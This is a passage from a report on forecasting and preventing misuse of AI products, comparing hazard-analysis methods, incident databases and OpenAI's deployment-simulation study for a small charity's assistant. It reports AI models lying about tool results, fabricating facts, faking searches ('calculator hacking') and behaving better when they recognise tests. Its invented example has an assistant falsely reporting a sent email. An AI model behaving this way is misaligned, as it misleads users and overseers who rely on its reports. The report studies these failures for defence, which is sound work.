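| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), but together these made up only about half of the recorded harms. The gap was clearest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of the harms, nearly four times the share developers gave to all malicious use. The unaided lists in the Farsight study show a similar pattern.

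But comparing shares does not show how many misuse paths a list missed. Suppose one of the charity's 18 items, or 6% of its list, concerned impersonation, and half of the later incidents were impersonation. The comparison would suggest a serious gap in the list, although the charity had listed the path. The comparison can also hide misses, because a list and a set of incidents could both be 22% malicious use and have no path in common.

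The model cards are also weak forecasts. A card describes a model that thousands of people might build into different products, and the developer can edit the card after release. The comparison does not match each card with later incidents involving that model. Some of the warnings are too vague to test. One card warned that its model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Another, for a model that makes videos, listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues connect this risk with an incident in which criminals used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. But they note that such a broad description could fit many harms and does little to prevent any of them.

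Other researchers have compared forecasts with the news without testing a prediction about a particular product. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) used categories of harm from news coverage to examine descriptions of impacts generated by language models. This tests whether the descriptions cover the same kinds of harm that journalists report.

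Tang and colleagues came closer to a forecast with their system for recommending past incidents. They trained it on data up to October 2024, then had it recommend incidents for products from the following 20 months. It beat a generic baseline in 85.3% of comparisons, but a language model again judged them. The researchers also collected 1,688 new incidents from those same months. They could have used these to check whether any of the newer products later had an incident like the ones the system recommended, although few small products would appear in such a collection.

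### What the records leave out

All of these comparisons depend on which incidents are recorded in a database. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes such counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm, because people report so few cases. If nobody reports an incident, a correct forecast of it looks like a false alarm, and a failure to forecast it isn't counted.

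The databases also cannot show how likely an incident is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this would require knowing how widely the systems involved are used and what share of incidents is reported. For example, ten reported scams could mean that a product is dangerous, that many people use it or that journalists watch it closely.

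Researchers can have good reasons to leave some misuse out of a set of incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) narrowed 1,123 relevant incidents to 480, partly by excluding scams and impersonation. That made sense for a study of how organisations answer for their systems. But anyone who tested the charity's list against those 480 cases would find no impersonation, and could wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen.

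User complaints could reveal accidents that no newspaper would cover. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Users most often described unreliable answers, and their concerns differed from those in research on the systems themselves. Such posts are less useful for finding misuse, because the person who misuses a product has no reason to complain and the victim may never have used it. The woman whose former partner emails her landlord, for example, might not know that an AI system was involved.

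### What OpenAI expected and what it found

A developer can see some misuse that never becomes news. OpenAI has published accounts of the misuse it expected and the misuse it found, though it did not set down a fixed list in advance for outsiders to check.

When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*. The same concern shaped its rules for GPT-3, a more powerful model that it opened to outside developers in 2020. Over the first two years, OpenAI stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

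| Misuse | Before release | After release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political disinformation from GPT-3 | A main concern | Apparently among the attempts that OpenAI stopped | A hit, at least for the broad category |
| Long misleading articles | Expected, so OpenAI limited the length of outputs | The limit had little effect on violations of its rules | Probably the wrong path |
| Malware from Codex, a model that writes code | A main concern | No figures in the account | Unresolved |
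| Spam for dubious medical products | Less prominent in the risk assessments | Found in real use | Missed or underrated |
| Role-play of racist fantasies | Less prominent in the risk assessments | Found in real use | Missed or underrated |

A test should score paths separately from categories, as the limit on length shows. Earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles written by people, so OpenAI assumed that language models would produce more of them. After a pilot study, it came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw more attention to it could be the greater danger. OpenAI's forecast that people would use GPT-3 for propaganda was reasonable, but the length limit it adopted in response probably guarded against the wrong path.

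Medical spam and racist role-play are harder to classify. OpenAI says it failed to anticipate some misuse and anticipated other misuse but underestimated how common it would be. It does not say which applies to these two examples. The company needed a better way to think of possible misuses if nobody had listed them, and better estimates of frequency or an early count of actual misuse if somebody had.

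The company admits that it was slower to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as a research project rather than a product. More brainstorming about possible harms would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

Another, less obvious weakness of this account as evidence is that OpenAI first built its detection systems around the misuse it expected, so it was more likely to catch that misuse than anything else. A team that looks only for the misuse on its list will find cases that match and overlook the rest, so the person who records incidents should not have seen the list.

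Later reports show that ordinary crime had become a regular concern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) lists scams and spam alongside covert influence operations, child exploitation and malicious cyber activity. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title describes criminals who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network ran a "pig butchering" scam, in which a criminal befriends someone over time and then persuades them to make a fake investment. Its targets were often American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and it approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf.

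No team could have predicted the golf, but a team could know what to monitor without that detail. "A scammer uses the product to write convincing first messages to strangers" is specific enough for that, unlike "fraud". These reports can help a team judge whether its items describe paths that criminals use. A team can't calculate recall from them, because they contain only the operations that the company detected and chose to publish. A fair comparison would also need a risk document for the model that the criminals used, dated before its release.

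### Simulating a release

OpenAI has also tested a method that depends less on imagination. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show an unreleased model real conversations and measure how often it misbehaves:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
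2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a language model that grades the replies, and use its counts as forecasts.
5. After release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The main test covered GPT-5.4 and 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, help with crimes, made-up facts and false statements about what a software tool had returned. The researchers also looked back at GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, comparing simulated with actual rates and using the original GPT-5 as the starting point. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

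Simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. However, three of those five concerned extremism, where the older test found no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change.

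The 13 cases are also limited to those where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which nobody could know before release. Across all 27 comparable cases, simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the older tests in 16 (59%), a smaller lead than in the headline figures.

Simulation had less of an advantage over a simpler method, which assumed that each behaviour would remain as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in the previous model, GPT-5.2. Simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where behaviour changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where it did not. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

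| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold and predicted that it would fall, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

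Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is also the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of from this series of releases. Their automated audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards, and they describe the result as limited evidence based on one fairly common behaviour.

The study shows why forecasters should keep dated versions of their forecasts, since readers can see what changed and when. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found mistakes in the figures for both rival methods. For example, they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than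 it was. Correcting the mistakes weakened the case for simulation on both comparisons.

Hazard exercises could use the same comparison. Before its session, the charity could list the misuse it had already seen in older services, such as its telephone helpline, and keep that list unchanged as a baseline. If the exercise predicted later incidents no better than the baseline did, the charity could have skipped the exercise.

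Simulation also has an advantage over tests that people write by hand, because models can often recognise those and may then behave better than they would with the public. A language model labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

A product that takes actions is harder to simulate. Testers can't let an unreleased assistant send real emails to landlords, so another model has to invent the replies. In a trial with OpenAI's internal coding assistant, a language model tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. It did no better than chance when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past tool use.

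Most small teams have no earlier conversations to reuse, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Even OpenAI's data left out conversations with attached files and those in products that other developers had built on its models. Both gaps affect the charity, because its assistant is such a product and tenants upload letters to it.

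The more basic limitation is that the method forecasts misbehaviour by a model rather than misuse by people. The two overlap when a model helps someone who openly asks for help with a crime. But the man looking for his former partner would send a polite request and the assistant would write an accurate email, so a grader checking the reply for misbehaviour would probably find nothing wrong.

The sample could also miss rare misuse. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Because the method reuses messages that people wrote to an older model, it can't show how people will behave when a new model gives them new opportunities. If the charity's previous assistant could only answer questions, its records would contain no attempts to misuse the email function.

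## Which parts would carry over to a small AI deployment, and at what cost?

The parts of the older methods that take the least time would probably carry over best: having people write alone first, a few guide words, an attacker's role and a named owner for each action. Numerical scores would not carry over well. None of the experiments described so far tested these parts on an AI product that a small team then released, so the case for them rests on tests in other settings and on analogy. The invented session below takes about 16 person-hours in total, including two hours that five people spend together. That time is worth spending only if somebody can then change the product.

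### What the industrial methods rely on

A HAZOP team at a chemical plant has several advantages that a small AI team lacks, and US law guarantees some of them. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 federal standard (eCFR), requires the company to compile written information about the chemicals, process and equipment before an analysis begins. The team must include someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method, and it must consider earlier incidents. A new plant cannot start up until the company has resolved or carried out the recommendations. The company must also review almost every later change and update the analysis at least every five years.

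| Condition | Chemical plant | Small AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable design | The plant stays much the same for years | The supplier can change the model, and the team may edit its instructions every week |
| Detailed drawings | Diagrams show the pipes, valves and alarms | The team has some code and a page of instructions, and nobody can draw what happens inside the model |
| Trained leader | Someone on the team knows the method | Probably nobody does |
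| Mixed team | Engineers work with the plant's operators | A few people do several jobs each |
| Known physics | Engineers can calculate what a deviation will do | Users can type anything, and the same request can get different answers |
| Control over safeguards | The company owns its alarms and valves | The supplier runs some safeguards and may not explain them |
| Legal duty | The plant may not start with unresolved recommendations | Often nothing as specific |

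The lack of drawings is a smaller problem than open-ended input, because a team can apply guide words to a function without a diagram. A pipe has a flow, a pressure and a temperature, but nobody can write a short list of everything a tenant might type. The team can instead analyse what the product can do. Whatever message it receives, the housing charity's assistant can only answer a question, read a letter or email a landlord.

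Structured hazard exercises work only for products with a narrow purpose. Doshi, Hong and colleagues argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for such a wide scope. A small team that gives its assistant access to a web browser and a payment account would face the same difficulty.

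A team that can't rely on known physics also has to treat every item on its list as a guess. The HAZOP team in the solvent tank example could calculate that the tank would overflow in an hour, but the charity's developer has to test the assistant to find out how often it will skip an identity check.

Small teams have some advantages. They can change software in an afternoon, whereas moving a pipe may take months. The people who build the product and those who know its users may fit in one room. The charity can switch off the email function and still have a useful assistant.

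### How developers handle risk now

Small companies find this work harder than large ones do. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. Awareness of possible harms had grown since 2019, but more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often put this work behind other development. Start-ups had particular trouble finding time for it because they were under pressure to survive and had no dedicated staff. Only two of the studies included a controlled experiment, so the review is a good guide to what practitioners say but offers little evidence about which practices work.

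The most detailed recent account comes from a large company. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom were building AI agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then diagrammed the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the safeguards against it.

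IBM had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, and all the participants had already worked on such risks. Even so, nine said they relied on their own judgement because the organisation had little established guidance on agents. One said there were "zero resources available". Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their job. Twenty-two developers said safeguards added engineering work, and nine had put them off for lack of time. Each number includes only people who raised the subject in an interview, so the true figures could be higher.

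A charity with ten staff would probably have even less guidance than IBM's developers. Ownership might be simpler in such a small team, but the supplier owns the most important component.

Lee and colleagues also found that developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance or users abandoning it, and paid less attention to wider harms. If the charity's staff ask only what could go wrong, they may list ways the assistant could disappoint tenants, so the prompts need to direct them towards ways it could hurt someone.

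A small team can more easily avoid two problems described in the interviews by Martelaro and colleagues. One interviewee had introduced a new hazard analysis method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's timetable. Another said colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The charity can use a shorter method and invite its caseworkers to the discussions.

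### The components one by one

In the table below, "test" means an experiment compared people with and without something close to the component, even if the task was different. "Analogy" means the component is established or looks promising in another field.

| Component | Support for transfer | Version for a small team |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone first | Test, on general ideas | Ten to 15 minutes of silent notes |
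| Assuming failure | Analogy | One story in which the product helped someone cause harm |
| Guide words | Analogy | Five words, applied to actions the product can take |
| An attacker's role | Test, of where people look | One person with a motive and limited means |
| An outsider | Analogy | Someone who knows the people at risk |
| Past incidents as prompts | Analogy | A few cases, read after writing alone |
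| Numerical scores | Neither | None; sort items into fix, test, watch and drop |
| Named owners for actions | Analogy | One name and one date beside each item |
| Repetition after changes | Analogy | New tests after a model update, a new session after a new function |

Having people write down ideas alone has the strongest support. According to *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, groups of four who talk produce only about half as many ideas as four people working separately. Much of that research used students, but Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson (2008), in *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting*, gave employees a difficult problem from their own organisation. Those who worked alone, typing their ideas, produced at least as many as those in groups. Neither source counted hazards, but one reason groups do worse is that people have to wait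 for others to finish speaking, which would happen whatever the subject.

It is less clear whether the notes should be anonymous. *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance* describes inconsistent results, because anonymity reduces fear of judgement but also makes it easier to contribute nothing. In a team of five, colleagues may recognise each other's concerns even without names.

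The best test of assuming failure used experienced professionals and a plan to upgrade a torpedo, so its results apply to an AI assistant only by analogy. The exercise takes only a few minutes, so a team loses little if it doesn't help.

Several researchers have adapted guide words to software and robots. *EHAZOP* (2024) turned them into "what if" questions about an assistive robot, such as what would happen if a function happened earlier than the user expects or had the opposite effect. The study was a proof of concept and did not compare the method with open discussion.

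Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried an adapted form of STPA on an everyday product, an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they listed 20 types of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model took a few minutes to go from losses to hazards and cost less than two dollars. They then used it to help merge the hazards into 50. They also checked one control action against a list much like guide words: absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early.

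Hong and colleagues say that without the exercise they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the assistant recommending trails in dangerous conditions. But they did not compare their list with one made without the exercise. They went on to design safeguards for three hazards (poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring and no way to withdraw consent), but not for dangerous trail recommendations.

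A model can therefore list hazards with almost no effort from the team, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter. Reading and judging 1,159 hazards would take about 97 hours at five minutes each. Even the merged list of 50 would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies other problems with using a model, including unlogged calls, results from different model versions and a tampered product description that steers the analysis. A small team can reduce these problems by saving the prompt, the description and the model's name with each list.

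Experiments indirectly support having people play the attacker. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the area of risk named in testers' instructions affected which harms they found about as much as the choice of model did. It concludes that an exercise can't rule out harms that testers weren't told to look for. The testers were attacking working models, but the finding probably carries over to listing hazards. A team that nobody has asked to think about stalking may not think of it, and adding the question takes almost no effort. Farsight's users also paid more attention to misuse after using it. Neither result shows that people who play an attacker find more misuse paths that would work.

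The evidence for using an outsider comes from interviews. Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) spoke to 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. One said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

Experts are not always the best outsiders to consult. At a company building an AI therapist, psychologists suggested standard questionnaires, but users found the questions confusing or unsatisfying when an AI asked them. Outside specialists are also expensive and short of time, according to Deng and colleagues. The charity might learn more from two hours with a tenant or a domestic abuse adviser than from a day with an AI consultant.

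Past incidents are an obvious source of prompts, and US law requires chemical companies to use them, but it may matter when a team reads them. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* describes an experiment in which people listed uses for an umbrella or a shield, some with Google and some without. Researchers then combined the lists into simulated groups. For the umbrella, Google helped groups of up to eight, but larger groups produced more distinct ideas without it. For the shield, the search results were not useful, and groups of every size did better without them. If hazards work the same way, relevant incidents should help a small team and irrelevant ones could hold it back. Having each person write down hazards alone before reading about incidents could reduce that risk and would take little extra effort.

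Numerical scores have neither kind of support. The hospital FMEA teams and the people who rated harms in the Farsight study disagreed widely in their scores. A small team is better off sorting items into four groups: fix before release, test, watch after release, and drop.

Named owners and repetition are established practice in industry, where the law requires a written schedule for actions and a review of changes. Repetition is harder to copy. An interviewee told Martelaro and colleagues that the work never ends, because a team has to start its review again as soon as it finishes. The charity can't hold a two-hour session every time its supplier updates the model, but it can rerun its tests of the items already on the list and hold a new session only when the assistant gains a new function.

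### A two-hour session at the housing charity

All the items and counts in the following example session are invented. They show how to run a session and keep score, but not how well the method works.

The five participants are two caseworkers, the developer, the director and an adviser from a domestic abuse service. Beforehand, the developer spends two hours writing a one-page description of what the assistant can do, who can use it, what information it can access and which safeguards belong to the supplier.

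1. **15 minutes:** Everyone writes down alone what could go wrong. The developer keeps these notes unchanged as a baseline.
2. **45 minutes:** The team applies five guide words to "send an email to the landlord".
3. **20 minutes:** Everyone takes the role of an attacker, based on an old call to the charity's helpline: "You have one old letter addressed to your former partner. Find out where she lives now."
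4. **15 minutes:** Everyone explains a failure: "It is six months after release, and the assistant has helped someone hurt a tenant. How did it happen?"
5. **25 minutes:** The team merges duplicates and gives each remaining item an owner and a date.

The developer then checks each item on a test version of the assistant, with invented tenants and landlords.

| Prompt | Item | Result |
|---|---|---|
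| No | The email fails to send, but the assistant tells the tenant that it has gone | Real |
| More | Someone floods a landlord with hundreds of emails | False alarm: the mail server stops after three a day |
| Other than | Someone other than the tenant uses an old letter as proof of identity and has the landlord reply to a new address | Real |
| Other than | The email goes to a former letting agent whose address is on an old letter | Real |
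| As well as | A request for a repair also mentions the tenant's debts | Real |
| Early | The email goes before the tenant has approved the wording | Real |
| Attacker | He asks the landlord for the new tenancy agreement | Duplicate of the old-letter path |
| Attacker | He asks the landlord to confirm her new phone number | Duplicate: same steps, same safeguard |
| Attacker | He has the assistant look up her address in the charity's files | False alarm: the assistant can't open them |
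| Attacker | He reads her past conversations on a device where she is still logged in | Real |
| Failure story | A former partner found her through her landlord | Duplicate |
| Failure story | After a model update, the assistant stopped asking for proof of identity | Real: it already forgets in two of 20 tries |
| Failure story | A caseworker saw a strange email but didn't know whom to tell | Real |
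| Failure story | Tenants lost trust in AI | False alarm: this describes no way to cause harm |

The team wrote 14 items, three of them duplicates. Eight of the remaining 11 are real, so precision is 73%. If the notes from the first 15 minutes already included the failed email, the former letting agent and the debts, the rest of the session added five real items. Only two of the eight, the old letter and the logged-in device, are complete misuse paths. The other six are accidents or weaknesses that would make misuse easier.

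The path through the old letter came up four times, so the charity could save time by dropping one of the prompts. The session covered only one of the assistant's three functions, so the misread eviction date never came up.

A team of two should expect to list fewer threats than a larger team. Mbaka and Tuma found that pairs of students listed fewer valid threats than the teams of four or five in the original STRIDE experiment, and they attributed the difference to team size.

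The charity can base its design changes on the analysis by Doshi and colleagues, who examined a calendar assistant that can also send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's coworkers, although nobody has attacked it. The researchers propose sorting the assistant's actions into those to block, those to require, those to allow without asking and those that need the user's confirmation. Software outside the model enforces these rules, so the assistant can't bypass them.

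In a simplified mathematical model of this idea, private information could leak without the rules but not with them. The enforcement software did not yet exist, and the model did not cover hazards that nobody had written a rule for.

The charity makes two changes on the same principle:

- The mail software fills in the landlord's address and the reply address, using only addresses that a caseworker has confirmed.
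- The assistant can send three fixed types of message, such as a repair request, once the tenant has approved the text. Any other email waits for a caseworker, who phones the tenant on the number in her file if the email asks for documents or personal details.

These changes deal with five of the eight real items: the old letter, the former letting agent, the debts, the unapproved wording and the forgotten identity check. The other three need smaller fixes, such as logging users out automatically and telling caseworkers whom to contact.

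The changes also make the assistant less useful. Lee and colleagues found the same conflict between safety and usefulness at IBM, where developers often made an agent safer by limiting what it could do without a person. Asking users to confirm everything is not a good solution, because people who see too many requests learn to click through them. If ten emails a week need a caseworker's approval and each takes six minutes, approvals will take the charity 52 hours a year, far more than the session took.

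### What else the same hours could buy

| Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing the page | 2 |
| Five people for two hours | 10 |
| Checking 11 items at about 20 minutes each | 4 |
| Total before any changes | 16 |

The session takes the charity about three person-hours for each of the five real items it adds. Building the two design changes might take the developer another 12 hours. The session takes as long as the SWIFT workshop at the warfarin service, and much less time than the 42 person-hours each hospital FMEA team spent or the 700 spent on the offshore HAZOP.

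A more thorough analysis can be worth the time at a large company. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months to study the reliability of a service. The defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. If they worked half-time, that is about 800 hours, or 200 per incident. But this judgement was made in hindsight, and a major incident at Google can be extremely expensive, so a charity can't expect a similar return.

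The charity could also spend its 16 hours in other ways:

| Alternative | What 16 hours could cover | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the live system | 96 attempts at ten minutes each | Misuse that nobody thinks of trying |
| A limited release | A review of 320 conversations at three minutes each | Misuse by people without access |
| Logging | A basic log and a short weekly check for a few months | Harm that happens outside the assistant |
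| A published checklist | Three hours to adapt it and 13 hours of testing | Dangers particular to the charity's tenants |

Testing gives better evidence about each item because it shows what the assistant does. If a fault appears in 2% of attempts, 96 attempts have an 86% chance of revealing it, but the chance falls to 9% if the fault appears once in 1,000 attempts. Both figures assume that the testers try something that can trigger the fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model can change what red teaming finds.

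A limited release can reveal problems that nobody imagined. But the charity would invite tenants whom its caseworkers know, so the man looking for his former partner would not be among them. Even if reviewers found no misuse in 320 conversations, the true rate in conversations with similar users could be almost 1%. Logging covers everyone who uses the assistant, but it usually reveals misuse only after someone has tried it. The log would also hold private conversations that the charity would have to protect.

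Copying a checklist is the cheapest option, and it may be enough for common problems. However, more than 100 of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that guidelines and tools were too abstract for real development work, and checklists needed considerable adaptation to the product's field. A general checklist might include "impersonation", but probably not landlords who send documents to anyone who asks.

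These options work better together. A list of misuse paths gives testers something specific to try, and their tests remove the false alarms. With only 16 hours, the charity would probably do best to hold a shorter, one-hour session with three people, which would take about five person-hours including preparation and sorting. It could then spend the other 11 on testing and a basic log. No study cited here has compared these ways of dividing the time, so this is a judgement based on what each method can reveal.

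If the assistant only answered general questions about housing law, most of the danger would come from wrong answers, and nearly all the hours should go to testing. A hazard exercise is easier to justify when a product can act on someone's behalf or handles information that one person could use against another.

### Do AI teams act on what they find?

AI teams often leave known problems in place. Cobalt, which sells security testing, analysed its tests of more than 2,700 organisations. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk problems in products built on language models, the lowest rate for any type of application. Cobalt's technology chief blames this largely on faults in the models themselves, which customers often can't repair.

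Cobalt profits when companies worry about security, and its figures concern flaws that testers had demonstrated. A team may find it even easier to ignore an item that exists only on a list. But a customer can often block a misuse path without repairing the model. The charity can't retrain its supplier's model to recognise an impostor, but it can control where its own mail software sends emails.

Timing is another obstacle. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means delaying the release. One interviewee described a team that found it could interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system. Its leaders ordered it to stop the attacks, and the interviewee said the leaders wanted the defending team to win. A hazard exercise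 has the advantage that a team can hold it before building anything.

Large AI developers don't always describe how they use their findings either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider's framework 0% on having a mechanism to feed red-teaming results into its risk models. The score reflects what the provider had written down, so its staff may do more in practice.

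Some organisations do not intend to act on what a hazard analysis finds. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that certain companies conduct one mainly to placate newer employees. The interviews also showed that a wish to avoid blame had discouraged organisations from looking for hazards. At New York City Cyber Command, by contrast, most trainees said they soon acted on their own plans. They had authority over their own work, and their leaders supported the study.

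### When the exercise is likely to be wasted

A session is most clearly wasted when its participants can't change the product or delay its release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that red teaming becomes a performance unless an organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. The same applies to a hazard list. A charity that files its list and releases the assistant unchanged has spent 16 hours and may have gained only false assurance.

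An exercise is also poor value for a team that already has serious unfixed problems. If the charity's developer knows that the assistant skips identity checks, she should fix that before looking for more. An exercise is also poor value when the supplier controls the parts that would need to change. A team that offers only a chat window on someone else's model can do little with a list of the model's weaknesses, and might do better to compare suppliers or restrict who can use the product.

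To decide whether a session is worth holding, the director can ask what the charity would do if the team found something serious. She might be willing to delay the assistant's release by a month or release it without the email function. If she would do neither, the caseworkers' time is better spent reading the log after release.
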